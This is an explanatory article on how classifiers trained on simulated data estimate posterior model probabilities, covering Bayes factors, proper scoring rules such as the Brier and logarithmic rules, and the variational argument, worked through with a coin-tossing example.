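# Proper scoring rules and the loss functions that make a classifier output the posterior probability of a model

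## What a posterior model probability is and how a classifier can estimate it

A posterior model probability is the probability that a particular model produced a set of data, given those data. A model here is a complete recipe for generating data, usually with some unknown numbers called parameters. Scientists want these probabilities when several theories could explain the same observations. For example, a neuroscientist may use data to help choose between two models of how a cell fires, or an epidemiologist between two models of how a disease spreads.

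Bayesian statistics gives a formula for the posterior probability of a model, but the formula contains an integral over all possible parameter values, and for many models nobody can compute it. A classifier, which is a function that guesses a label from data, avoids the integral. One simulates many data sets from each model, labels each data set with the model it came from, and trains the classifier on them. If the training penalty is of the right kind, the classifier's output for new data estimates the posterior probability.

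### Evidence, Bayes factor and odds

Take two models, M1 and M0, and data x. Before seeing x, an analyst gives each model a prior probability, p(M1) and p(M0), and the two sum to 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(M1|x) = p(x|M1) p(M1) / [ p(x|M1) p(M1) + p(x|M0) p(M0) ].

From here on, p on its own means p(M1|x). The formula assumes that one of the two models produced the data.

The quantity p(x|M1) is the evidence for M1, also known as the marginal likelihood. A model with parameters θ does not assign the data a single probability. It assigns one for each value of θ, and statisticians call this the likelihood, p(x|θ, M1). The evidence averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters, which records how plausible each value of θ was beforehand:

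p(x|M1) = ∫ p(x|θ, M1) p(θ|M1) dθ.

For continuous data these are probability densities, and nothing else changes. The evidence is a weighted average of the likelihood, so it always lies between the likelihood's smallest and largest values (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020, *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*). It is also the predicted probability of exactly these data, calculated before any data were seen.

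The Bayes factor K is the evidence of M1 divided by the evidence of M0. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio p/(1−p), because Bayes' theorem then shrinks to one multiplication:

posterior odds = K × prior odds.

Suppose K = 9. An analyst who starts at even odds ends at 9 to 1 in favor of M1, a probability of 0.9. A colleague who starts at 1 to 9 ends at even odds. They still disagree about how probable M1 is, but the data multiplied both their odds by the same factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the method to work by Harold Jeffreys in 1935, and report that the statistician I. J. Good credited Alan Turing with developing it independently at about the same time. Jeffreys also proposed verbal grades, which Kass and Raftery condense: a K between 3.2 and 10 is "substantial" evidence, between 10 and 100 "strong", and above 100 "decisive". They treat these grades as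 rough descriptions. One author they cite wanted odds of at least 1,000 to 1 for forensic evidence alone to settle a criminal trial.

### A coin with known answers

A coin-tossing example can be solved by hand. M0 is a fair coin, and M1 is a coin whose probability of landing heads, θ, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The data are k heads in 10 tosses. The two models are equally likely beforehand, so the prior odds are 1 and p = K/(1+K).

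M0 has no parameters, so its evidence is just the probability of k heads from a fair coin, C(10,k)/1024, where C(10,k) counts the ways to place k heads among 10 tosses. M1 needs the integral, and this one has an exact answer:

p(k|M1) = ∫ C(10,k) θ^k (1−θ)^(10−k) dθ = C(10,k) × k!(10−k)!/11! = 1/11.

The count k has dropped out. If every bias is equally plausible, all eleven possible counts are equally probable.

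| Heads k | Evidence of M0 | Evidence of M1 | Bayes factor K | Posterior probability p of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2461 | 0.0909 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.2051 | 0.0909 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.1172 | 0.0909 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.0439 | 0.0909 | 2.07 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.0098 | 0.0909 | 9.31 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0909 | 93.1 | 0.989 |

Counts below five mirror those above: one head gives the same K as nine.

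In the top row, M1 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 even though it includes the fair coin as a special case and its best-fitting bias explains five heads exactly as well as M0 does. It falls because the evidence averages over all biases, and most of them make five heads unlikely. The same averaging lowers K at nine heads. The best-fitting bias, 0.9, gives nine heads a probability of 0.387, about 40 times what the fair coin gives, but K is only 9.31. Llorente and colleagues call the ratio of the evidence to the best likelihood the Occam factor. For M1 at nine heads it is about 0.23, which measures how much leaving the bias open reduces the evidence.

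Lancaster University's course notes *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2* work through the nine-heads case and get the same posterior probability of 0.903 for the biased coin. They also run a conventional significance test on the same tosses, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This p-value is easy to misread as the probability that the coin is fair, which is actually 0.097, more than four times as large.

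### Why the evidence is hard to compute

The coin integral can be solved in one line because there is only one parameter and the likelihood has a convenient shape. Kass and Raftery note that exact answers exist for certain standard families of models with matching priors. Other models need numerical methods, and general-purpose integration software does badly on them. With a moderate or large sample, the likelihood has a narrow peak that a routine can easily miss unless it is given the peak's location. Methods that first find the peak and then integrate around it work for up to roughly eight parameters.

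Averaging the likelihood over parameter values drawn at random from the prior gives an unreliable estimate of the marginal likelihood, because nearly all the draws land where the likelihood is close to zero. A few draws then determine the result, and a second run gives a different answer. The fraction of useful draws shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. If the data confine each parameter to a tenth of its prior range, one draw in ten is useful with one parameter, but only one in 10^20 with 20 parameters.

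Statisticians have developed many better schemes, most of which draw parameters from a more promising distribution than the prior and then correct for the difference. These schemes help a good deal but do not remove the problem. Bridge sampling, for example, starts from many draws from the distribution of the parameters given the data, and Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, note that obtaining those draws already takes a lot of computation. Nested sampling is among the most popular methods for computing evidence, but Jeffrey and Wandelt (2023), in *Evidence Networks*, say it becomes onerous at around a hundred parameters, and they had to cap it at 10^8 likelihood evaluations in their own comparison. All of this computation must also be repeated for each new data set.

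For some models the likelihood itself cannot be computed, so there is nothing to integrate. Many scientific models exist only as simulators, programs that take parameter values and random numbers and return artificial data. Running a simulator is easy, but finding the probability that it returns a particular x requires summing over every random path the program could take, which is usually infeasible. The evidence then requires a further integral over the parameters. Jeffrey and Wandelt also include cases with no evident parameters, such as a collection of natural images.

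They also observe that p(x|M1) does not contain θ, so there may be ways to obtain the evidence other than integrating over the parameters. This motivates the classifier approach.

### From simulations to a classifier

Radev, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2021), in *Amortized Bayesian Model Comparison With Evidential Deep Learning*, give the procedure as an algorithm, building on earlier work that used other kinds of classifier. For two models it comes to this:

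1. Pick a model at random, M1 with probability p(M1) and otherwise M0. Set the label m to 1 for M1 and to 0 for M0.
2. Draw values for that model's parameters from their prior.
3. Run the model with those values to produce data x.
4. Discard the parameters and keep the pair (x, m).
5. Repeat many times, then train a function f, normally a neural network, to predict m from x by making an average penalty as small as possible.

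Discarding the parameter values in step 4 replaces the integral over the parameters. Because those values were drawn from the prior, the simulated data from M1 follow the evidence p(x|M1) once the values are discarded. The pairs are therefore random draws from the joint distribution of data and labels, in which p(x, m=1) = p(M1) p(x|M1) and p(x, m=0) = p(M0) p(x|M0). Among pairs with the same x, the expected fraction with label 1 is p(x, m=1) divided by the sum of the two terms, which by Bayes' theorem is the posterior probability p.

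If we simulate 22,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, about 11,000 will come from each model. M1 produces every count of heads about 1,000 times, while M0 produces nine heads about 107 times. Of the roughly 1,107 sequences with nine heads, about 90 per cent therefore have the label 1, in agreement with the table. For five heads, M1 produces about 1,000 sequences and M0 about 2,700, so the fraction with the label 1 is 0.27.

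Counting works here because only eleven outcomes are possible. In Jeffrey and Wandelt's main test problem, each data set has 100 real-valued measurements, so no simulated x occurs twice. Instead of counting, we fit a function that estimates the posterior probability at each x by generalizing from similar data sets. Training uses only x and the label, not the parameters, so in principle a model with a hundred parameters is no harder to handle than a model with one.

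Almost all the computing goes into training, and a trained network then needs very little computation for each new data set, a property known as amortisation. Radev and colleagues tested their method on a close relative of the coin problem, in which two models differ only in how tightly their priors concentrate the bias around one half. Training took about 15 minutes, and the network then processed 5,000 data sets in under two seconds. Software packages such as *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) now automate the whole procedure.

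With more than two models, f can return one number per model. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) instead trains a separate two-way classifier for each pair of models and combines their outputs. Simply averaging a model's pairwise results gives a posterior that is too confident in the leading model. Two models are enough for everything that follows.

### Loss and expected loss

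Step 5 left the penalty unspecified. A loss function V(f(x), m) is the penalty for output f(x) when the true label is m. The expected loss averages it over the joint distribution of data and labels:

I[f] = Σ_m ∫ V(f(x), m) p(x, m) dx,

where the sum runs over m = 0 and m = 1. Mathematicians call I a functional, a rule that assigns a number to a whole function. If f changes at a single possible data set of nonzero probability, I[f] can change too. Nobody can evaluate I[f] directly, since it contains the same unknown p(x, m), but the N simulated pairs supply an estimate,

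I[f] ≈ (1/N) Σ_j V(f(x_j), m_j),

and this average is what training pushes down. The minimiser f* is the function that makes I[f] as small as possible when any function at all is allowed. A real network only approximates f*, because it can represent a limited range of functions, sees a finite number of simulations, and may stop training at a solution that is not the best one.

The network is trained on labels of zero and one, not on the target probabilities, such as 0.903 for nine heads. Whether it learns to output those probabilities depends on V, and a reasonable-looking V can fail. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, with any output above one half counting as a guess of M1. On the coin problem, the best policy is to guess M1 for two heads or fewer and for eight or more, and M0 in between. That policy is wrong on 5/11 of the sequences from M1 and 112/1024 of those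 from M0, so the expected loss is about 0.28. A function that returns the exact values of p achieves this minimum, but so does one that returns 0.51 for the extreme counts and 0.49 for the rest, and so does one that returns 1 for the extreme counts and 0 for the rest. Training on the error rate therefore does not favour the exact probabilities over the other two.

So the choice of loss determines what the output means. We can judge a loss by whether the best possible f under that loss reproduces the last column of the coin table.

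## Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the outcome that followed, and returns a penalty. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the theory for human forecasters, but the same mathematics applies to classifiers. For any one data set x, the event that M1 produced the data has some true probability p, and the classifier outputs a number f between 0 and 1, much as a weather forecaster states the chance of rain.

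### Three penalties for the same forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and may report any number f from 0 to 1. Let m be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Here are three possible penalties:

- The Brier rule, or squared rule, charges (f − m)².
- The logarithmic rule charges −ln f if it rains and −ln(1 − f) if it stays dry. Either way, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened.
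- The linear rule charges the distance between f and m, which is 1 − f if it rains and f if it stays dry.

The forecaster gives rain a weight of 0.7 and a dry day a weight of 0.3, so the expected penalties are

Brier: 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f²

logarithmic: −0.7 ln f − 0.3 ln(1 − f)

linear: 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f.

| Reported f | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
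| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The expected Brier and logarithmic penalties are lowest at the honest report, f = 0.7, where they equal 0.21 and 0.611. The expected linear penalty keeps falling until f = 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

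The same reasoning applies to any belief p, not just 0.7. The slope of the expected penalty with respect to f is 2(f − p) for the Brier rule and (f − p)/(f(1 − f)) for the logarithmic rule. Both slopes are negative when f is below p and positive when f is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest at f = p. For the linear rule the slope is 1 − 2p, which does not depend on f, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

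### The definition

Write V(f, m) for the penalty, as for a classifier's loss. When the true probability is p, the expected penalty of reporting f is

p V(f, 1) + (1 − p) V(f, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, the report f = p minimizes this expression. It is strictly proper if, for every p, every other report gives a larger value.

A proper rule must make the honest report optimal for every p. The linear rule does so only when p is 0, 1/2 or 1 (at 1/2, all reports tie), so it is improper. The error-rate loss from the coin example is proper but not strictly proper, because other reports have the same expected loss as the honest one.

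Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward and call a rule proper if honest reporting maximises the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery's results apply to penalties after a change of sign. Multiplying a penalty by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. The average of a proper penalty over many different events is also lowest, in expectation, when every report is honest. Weather services often publish skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

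### Where the idea came from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted to stop weather forecasters from gaming their grades. People at the Bureau had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. Brier observed that under many grading schemes, it is easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do, so forecasters are tempted to announce something other than what they expect.

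Brier proposed adding the squared errors for every category, so with two categories (rain and no rain) the score is twice the one in the table above and runs from 0 to 2. The paper's example has ten occasions, with rain on three. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 every time scores 0.42, and one who gives it 0.2 every time scores 0.44. Always predicting no rain, the most frequent outcome, would score 0.60. The example's actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19. The Bureau had used the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts, and Brier attributed most of the complaints to misunderstanding or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with confidence.

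Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea at least to I. J. Good in 1952, who was interested in how to pay consultants for their probability estimates. The logarithmic rule also goes back to that work. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of properness to John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem of paying a weatherman, based on his stated probabilities and the weather that follows, so that he reveals what he really thinks. McCarthy then asked how to make the weatherman carry out the experiments that the client would want. The answer was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

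According to the same letter, the mathematician Andrew Gleason found an error in the 1956 paper that affects the case of two possible outcomes. The later proofs cover that case. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability by using them to define and elicit a person's degrees of belief. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

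### The curve and its tangents

McCarthy and Savage also described every proper rule, and their description can be drawn as a graph. The true probability p is on the horizontal axis and the expected penalty is on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, say f = 0.9, the expected penalty p V(f, 1) + (1 − p) V(f, 0) is a straight line in p, with height V(f, 0) at p = 0 and V(f, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line.

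Next draw the expected penalty of honest reporting,

H(p) = p V(p, 1) + (1 − p) V(p, 0).

If the rule is proper, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so no line goes below H. The line for f meets H at p = f, where f is the honest report. If H is smooth, each line is therefore tangent to it. Since H lies on or below all of its tangents, it is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch.

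The argument also runs in the other direction. Take any smooth concave curve H, draw its tangent at each point f, and read the two penalties off the ends of the tangent:

V(f, 1) = H(f) + (1 − f) H′(f)

V(f, 0) = H(f) − f H′(f),

where H′ is the slope of the curve. The tangents to a concave curve never go below it, so the resulting rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. At a corner, where a curve has no unique tangent, any line that touches the corner and stays above the curve will do.

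According to the characterisation theorem, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a concave curve in this way. McCarthy and Savage dealt with finite sets of outcomes, where tangent planes replace the lines if there are more than two outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended the result to forecasts given as probability densities. Gneiting and Raftery proved a version for outcomes of any kind, and its only real restriction is that a penalty may be infinite only in limited cases, such as when the report gave probability zero to what happened. Statisticians call H a generalised entropy because for the logarithmic rule it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy that Claude Shannon used to measure uncertainty.

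For the Brier rule the curve is

H(p) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast, p(1 − p), rises from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the event is a toss-up, and falls back to 0 at p = 1. At p = 0.9 the curve has height 0.09 and slope −0.8. The tangent there has height 0.81 at p = 0 and 0.01 at p = 1, which are the Brier penalties for a report of f = 0.9 if the event does not happen and if it does.

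The regret is the extra expected penalty from reporting f when the true probability is p, so in the picture it is the vertical gap at p between the tangent drawn at f and the curve:

regret = H(f) + (p − f) H′(f) − H(p).

At p = 0.7, the tangent from 0.9 has height 0.25 and the curve has height 0.21, as in the table, so the regret is 0.04, or (0.9 − 0.7)². Substituting p(1 − p) into the formula gives a regret of exactly (f − p)² for every pair of values. Brier's weather example fits too, since the gap between 0.42 and 0.44 is 0.02, which is twice the square of 0.1.

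Mathematicians call a gap of this kind a Bregman divergence. For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Unlike the Brier regret, the log-loss regret changes if p and f swap places. It is 0.154 when the model reports 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, but 0.116 when the model reports 0.7 and the true probability is 0.9.

The linear rule is not proper because its lines are not tangent to its honest penalty. That penalty, 2p(1 − p), is concave, but the line for f = 0.7 has slope −0.4 where the curve has slope −0.8, so it crosses the curve and lies below it on one side. The lowest of these lines at each p trace a triangle that rises from 0 to one half and falls back to 0. Its two sides are the lines for the reports 0 and 1, so only those reports are optimal, except at the peak. The error-rate loss has the same triangle as its entropy.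 Because the sides are straight, the error rate is proper but not strictly proper.

### Calibration, accuracy and point estimates

Properness is a property of a scoring rule, while calibration and accuracy are properties of a set of forecasts and their outcomes. In the usual example, which Lindgren (2026) also uses in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were not calibrated, because it rained after only half of the forecasts of 80 per cent or more. Accuracy is the share of correct guesses, and the only thing about a forecast that affects it is which side of one half the forecast falls on.

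The coin problem from earlier, in which M0 is a fair coin and M1 has an unknown bias, shows how these ideas differ. The table compares four functions that each take the number of heads in ten tosses and return a probability for M1.

| Output | Correct guesses | Calibrated? | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior probability | 72% | yes | 0.187 |
| 0.51 where M1 is more probable, otherwise 0.49 | 72% | no | 0.246 |
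| Always 0.5 | 50% | yes | 0.250 |
| 1 where M1 is more probable, otherwise 0 | 72% | no | 0.282 |

Accuracy, like the error rate earlier, gives the exact posterior the same score as an underconfident function and a wildly overconfident one. Where the underconfident function returns 0.51, the true share of M1 is 0.83. Calibration does not distinguish the exact posterior from a constant 0.5, because half of all the sequences come from M1. The Brier penalty ranks the exact posterior first, as any strictly proper rule must. Under the logarithmic rule, the overconfident function would have an infinite average penalty. Brier noted that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not make forecasts useful. Useful forecasts also have to move towards 0 and 1 when the evidence allows it, a quality forecasters call sharpness.

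Proper scoring is also related to scoring a point estimate, a single best guess at an unknown quantity. Lindgren's notes use point estimates to explain why the linear rule fails. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean of the quantity, and expected absolute error is lowest at its median. For an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 1. Absolute error is a sensible way to score guesses at a median, and it fails here only because the task is to state a probability. Squared error succeeds because the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability that it is 1. For other quantities squared error is weaker, since many distributions share the same mean and it cannot distinguish between them.

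Lindgren also gives the example of scoring a forecast that consists of a mean and a variance by adding the variance to the squared error. This score rewards false confidence, as the linear rule does, because its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states a variance of zero, whatever the real uncertainty. Someone might still choose it in the belief that it penalises both bias and spread.

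### Which proper rule?

Properness arguably does little to narrow the choice of scoring rule. Every strictly concave function of the probability gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many, and the definition does not single out a best one. The exact probability gets the best expected score under all of them, but real forecasts are never exact. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data is available.

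After the coin lands heads in all ten tosses, the posterior probability that it is biased is 0.989. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.9999 and another reports 0.95. Their Brier regrets are about 0.0001 and 0.0016, so 0.9999 scores better under the Brier rule. Their logarithmic regrets are about 0.039 and 0.024, so 0.95 scores better under the logarithmic rule. The Brier rule penalizes the difference in probability, and 0.9999 is much closer to the posterior than 0.95 is. The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to errors in the odds. The posterior odds are 93 to 1, while the reports amount to odds of 9,999 to 1 and 19 to 1. The first report overstates the odds by a factor of more than 100, and the second understates them by a factor of about five.

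Some researchers have tried to single out one rule by adding a further requirement. Savage showed that for two outcomes, only the Brier rule, up to a constant factor, has a regret that stays the same when p and f swap places. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) explains that essentially only the logarithmic rule is left if the penalty may depend only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This result needs at least three possible outcomes, because with two the Brier penalty is the square of one minus that probability and so also meets the requirement. In a different argument for the logarithmic rule, Robert Winkler showed that using a payment rule to keep an assessor honest conflicts with using it to judge how good the assessor was, unless the rule is logarithmic.

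These requirements conflict and none is compulsory, so it seems more useful to start from how the probability will be used. Dawid shows that any decision problem, defined by a set of possible actions and a loss for each action under each outcome, generates a proper scoring rule. The score for a reported probability f is the loss, under the actual outcome, from the action that would be best if f were true. The rule is proper because an honest report leads to an action that minimizes expected loss under the forecaster's own probabilities.

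Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to act on the conclusion that M1 is true, and the loss from acting wrongly is nine times the loss from wrongly holding back. It should act only if p is above 0.9. The corresponding scoring rule gives reports of 0.2 and 0.85 the same penalty, since both lead the laboratory to hold back. This rule suits the laboratory, but not a colleague with different losses or anyone who wants to combine the result with other prior odds. A probability meant for many users needs a strictly proper rule, and users who care about large Bayes factors have reason to prefer one that is sensitive near 0 and 1, such as the logarithmic rule. However, one confident mistake can dominate an average of logarithmic penalties, while a single Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

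Properness is only a minimum requirement. It excludes penalties such as the linear rule, under which even a forecaster who knows the true probability can score better by reporting a different one. For a classifier, the choice among strictly proper rules would not matter if training could reach the exact minimum of the expected loss. In practice it does matter because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, the rules lead to different fits on a finite sample and vary in how hard they are to compute.

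## The variational argument step by step

Let A(f) be the loss V(f, 1), which applies when M1 produced the data, and let B(f) be V(f, 0), which applies when M0 did. The expected loss of a classifier f is then

I[f] = Σ_m ∫ V(f(x), m) p(x, m) dx = ∫ [A(f(x)) p(x, m=1) + B(f(x)) p(x, m=0)] dx.

Jeffrey and Wandelt find the minimiser of this functional in one line, by setting δI = 0 and citing standard methods of variational calculus. The steps they omit show why, and under what conditions, minimising over all possible functions splits into a separate small minimisation for each data set.

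### Eleven separate problems

In the coin problem, the data are the number of heads k in ten tosses, so a function of the data is just a list of eleven numbers, f_0 to f_10. With equal priors, the probability of getting k heads together with label 1 is 1/2 × 1/11 = 1/22, and the probability of k heads with label 0 is C(10,k)/2048. The integral becomes a sum:

I[f] = Σ_k [A(f_k)/22 + B(f_k) C(10,k)/2048].

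Each f_k appears in only one term of the sum, so changing f_9 does not affect the other ten terms. We can therefore minimize the sum by minimizing each term separately.

Under the squared loss, the term for nine heads is 0.0455(1 − f_9)² + 0.0049 f_9². Suppose a classifier starts out returning 0.5 for every count. Then I is 0.25, and the nine-heads term contributes 0.0126 of it. That term is lowest, at 0.0044, when f_9 = 0.903, the exact posterior probability. Changing f_9 from 0.5 to 0.903 lowers I by 0.0082, whatever the other ten numbers are. The term for five heads is lowest at f_5 = 0.27, again the exact posterior. With all eleven numbers at their best values, I is 0.187, the average Brier penalty of the exact posterior.

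For any differentiable loss, the slope of the term for k heads is zero when A′(f_k)/22 + B′(f_k) C(10,k)/2048 = 0. Dividing by the total probability of k heads turns the two weights into p and 1 − p:

p A′(f) + (1 − p) B′(f) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition. The same equation holds for continuous data, but it takes more work to get there.

### Perturbing the whole function

With continuous data, f has a value at each of infinitely many points x, and no single point has any weight in the integral, so we cannot differentiate I with respect to f(x) as we can with respect to f_9. The calculus of variations instead changes f over a whole range of x at once.

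We replace f by f + εη, where η(x) is any function, known as a test function, and ε is a small number. For a fixed f and η, I[f + εη] is an ordinary function of ε. If f minimises I, this function has its minimum at ε = 0, so its slope there is zero. That must hold for every choice of η. If the loss accepts only outputs between 0 and 1, f must lie strictly between them so that it can be either increased or decreased.

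To find the slope, expand the loss in powers of ε:

A(f + εη) = A(f) + εη A′(f) + ½ε²η² A″(f) + …

and do the same for B. Substituting both into the functional gives

I[f + εη] = I[f] + ε ∫ η(x) G(x) dx + ½ε² ∫ η(x)² S(x) dx + …

where

G(x) = A′(f(x)) p(x, m=1) + B′(f(x)) p(x, m=0)

and S(x) is the same expression with second derivatives in place of first derivatives. The slope at ε = 0 is the integral of ηG. Mathematicians call G the functional derivative of I and write it δI/δf. The appendix to *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) uses this as the definition: differentiate with respect to the small number, arrange the result as an integral of something times the test function, and that something is the functional derivative.

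The integral of ηG must be zero for every test function η. A single η would not be enough to show that G is zero, because positive and negative parts of ηG could cancel. If η is 1 where G is positive and 0 elsewhere, the integral is just the integral of G over the region where G is positive, which can be zero only if that region has measure zero. Setting η to 1 where G is negative and 0 elsewhere shows the same for the region where G is negative. So G(x) = 0, except perhaps on a set of measure zero.

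Now write p(x) for the density of the data under the two models together, so that p(x, m=1) = p(x) p and p(x, m=0) = p(x)(1 − p). The result becomes

p(x) [p A′(f(x)) + (1 − p) B′(f(x))] = 0,

which is the coin's stationarity condition multiplied by p(x).

*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a thesis in particle physics, works through these steps for the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic rule applied to a classifier. For this loss, A′ = −1/f and B′ = 1/(1 − f), so the condition gives f = p.

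*Quasiprobabilistic Density Ratio Estimation with a Reverse Engineered Classification Loss Function* (Drnevich, Jiggins and Cranmer, 2025) derives the general condition from the Euler–Lagrange equation, the standard tool for minimising functionals. The expected loss depends on f but not on its slope, so the term that would link neighbouring values of f drops out, leaving an algebraic equation at each x. That term remains in problems such as finding the shortest path, because a path's length depends on its slope.

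The derivation in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman, 2023) has an extra factor f′(x) in both terms. The factor does not belong there, because the derivative is with respect to the value of f, not x. It cancels, so the result is still correct.

A zero slope could also mark a maximum, so the second-order term is needed to confirm a minimum. If p A″(f) + (1 − p) B″(f) is positive at the solution for every x, then every small change to f raises I. If it is positive for all values of f, the conditional expected loss is convex (it curves upwards throughout), and the solution is its global minimum. For cross-entropy the expression is p/f² + (1 − p)/(1 − f)², which is positive everywhere. The thesis leaves that calculation to the reader but notes that the loss is convex in f, not in the weights of the network that represents f. Training adjusts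 the weights, so it can still get stuck before reaching the minimum.

### Holding the data fixed

A shorter derivation uses no derivative of I at all. Every joint probability factors as p(x, m) = p(x) p(m|x), so

I[f] = ∫ p(x) L(p, f(x)) dx, where L(p, f) = p A(f) + (1 − p) B(f).

The conditional expected loss L has the same form as the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports f when the true probability is p. Let f*(x) be the output that minimizes L at x. Then L(p, f(x)) ≥ L(p, f*(x)) for every function f and every x. Multiplying both sides by p(x), which is never negative, and integrating gives I[f] ≥ I[f*], which completes the proof.

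Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, makes the same point by contradiction. If a function had a smaller expected loss than f*, its conditional expected loss would have to be smaller at some x, but f* already has the smallest possible conditional expected loss there. Nachman attributes this step to the intermediate value theorem, but it only requires that an average cannot fall unless at least one of the averaged values falls.

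Subtracting the two expected losses shows what a wrong function costs:

I[f] − I[f*] = ∫ p(x) × (regret at x) dx.

In the coin example, the function that always returns 0.5 has a squared loss 0.063 above the minimum, which equals the average of (0.5 − p)² over the eleven counts.

Unlike the perturbation argument, the conditioning argument shows that f* is a global minimiser, not just a stationary point, and it works for losses with jumps, such as the error rate. Reid and Williamson (2018) build their theory on the conditioning argument in *Composite Binary Losses*. They call L the pointwise risk and write the smallest possible expected loss as the average over x of the smallest pointwise risk.

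If A and B are differentiable and the minimum of L lies inside the allowed range, the slope of L is zero there, and the stationarity condition returns. It is often more useful rearranged:

p/(1 − p) = −B′(f)/A′(f).

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal K times the prior odds. The right side depends only on the loss and the output. So anyone who knows the loss can convert the best possible output into posterior odds, provided that different outputs give different values of −B′/A′. For particular losses, the best possible output f is p itself, a distorted version of p, or the log odds.

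### What the argument assumes

The derivations rest on five premises:

- The training pairs follow the joint distribution whose posterior the analyst wants.
- f may be any measurable function, which means any function regular enough for its expected loss to have a value.
- The smallest expected loss is finite.
- At each x, the conditional expected loss has a minimum, and only one.
- The solution of the stationarity condition is that minimum.

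If the pairs come from the wrong joint distribution, the best output is still a posterior probability, but under the distribution that generated them. Suppose someone simulates the fair coin nine times as often as the biased one and reads the output as if the models had been equally likely. For nine heads, the posterior odds for the biased coin in the training set are 9.31 × 1/9, or about 1.03, so the best output under squared loss is 0.51 instead of 0.90.

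Weights in the loss have the same effect. Multiplying A by a1 and B by a0 changes the condition to a1 p A′(f) + a0 (1 − p) B′(f) = 0. *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods* (Letizia, Losapio and colleagues, 2022) uses such weights to cancel an imbalance in sample sizes. Its one-dimensional test compares 200,000 simulated reference values with about 2,000 data values and weights the data values 100 times as heavily.

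The freedom to choose any function matters because it lets us change f at one x without changing it at another. Suppose the classifier for the coin has to be a straight line, f_k = a + bk. All eleven terms then depend on the same a and b, so we cannot minimise them separately. The exact posterior is high at both ends, low in the middle and symmetric about five heads. The best straight line under squared loss therefore returns 0.5 for every count, with an expected loss of 0.25.

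Bùi and Combettes (2023), in *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, study when a minimum and an integral can be swapped. Without further conditions, the integral of the pointwise minima is only a lower bound on the minimum of the integral. In the straight-line example, the bound is 0.187 but no line gets below 0.25. One of the paper's conditions for equality is, roughly, that the set of allowed functions must include versions of a function that are changed on a chosen set of x and unchanged elsewhere. Straight lines don't meet this condition and, strictly, neither does any network of fixed size. A complexity penalty also prevents minimising separately at each x, because it typically depends on the values of f at many x together. Letizia and colleagues add such a penalty during training, so the function they fit to a finite sample is not exactly the pointwise minimiser.

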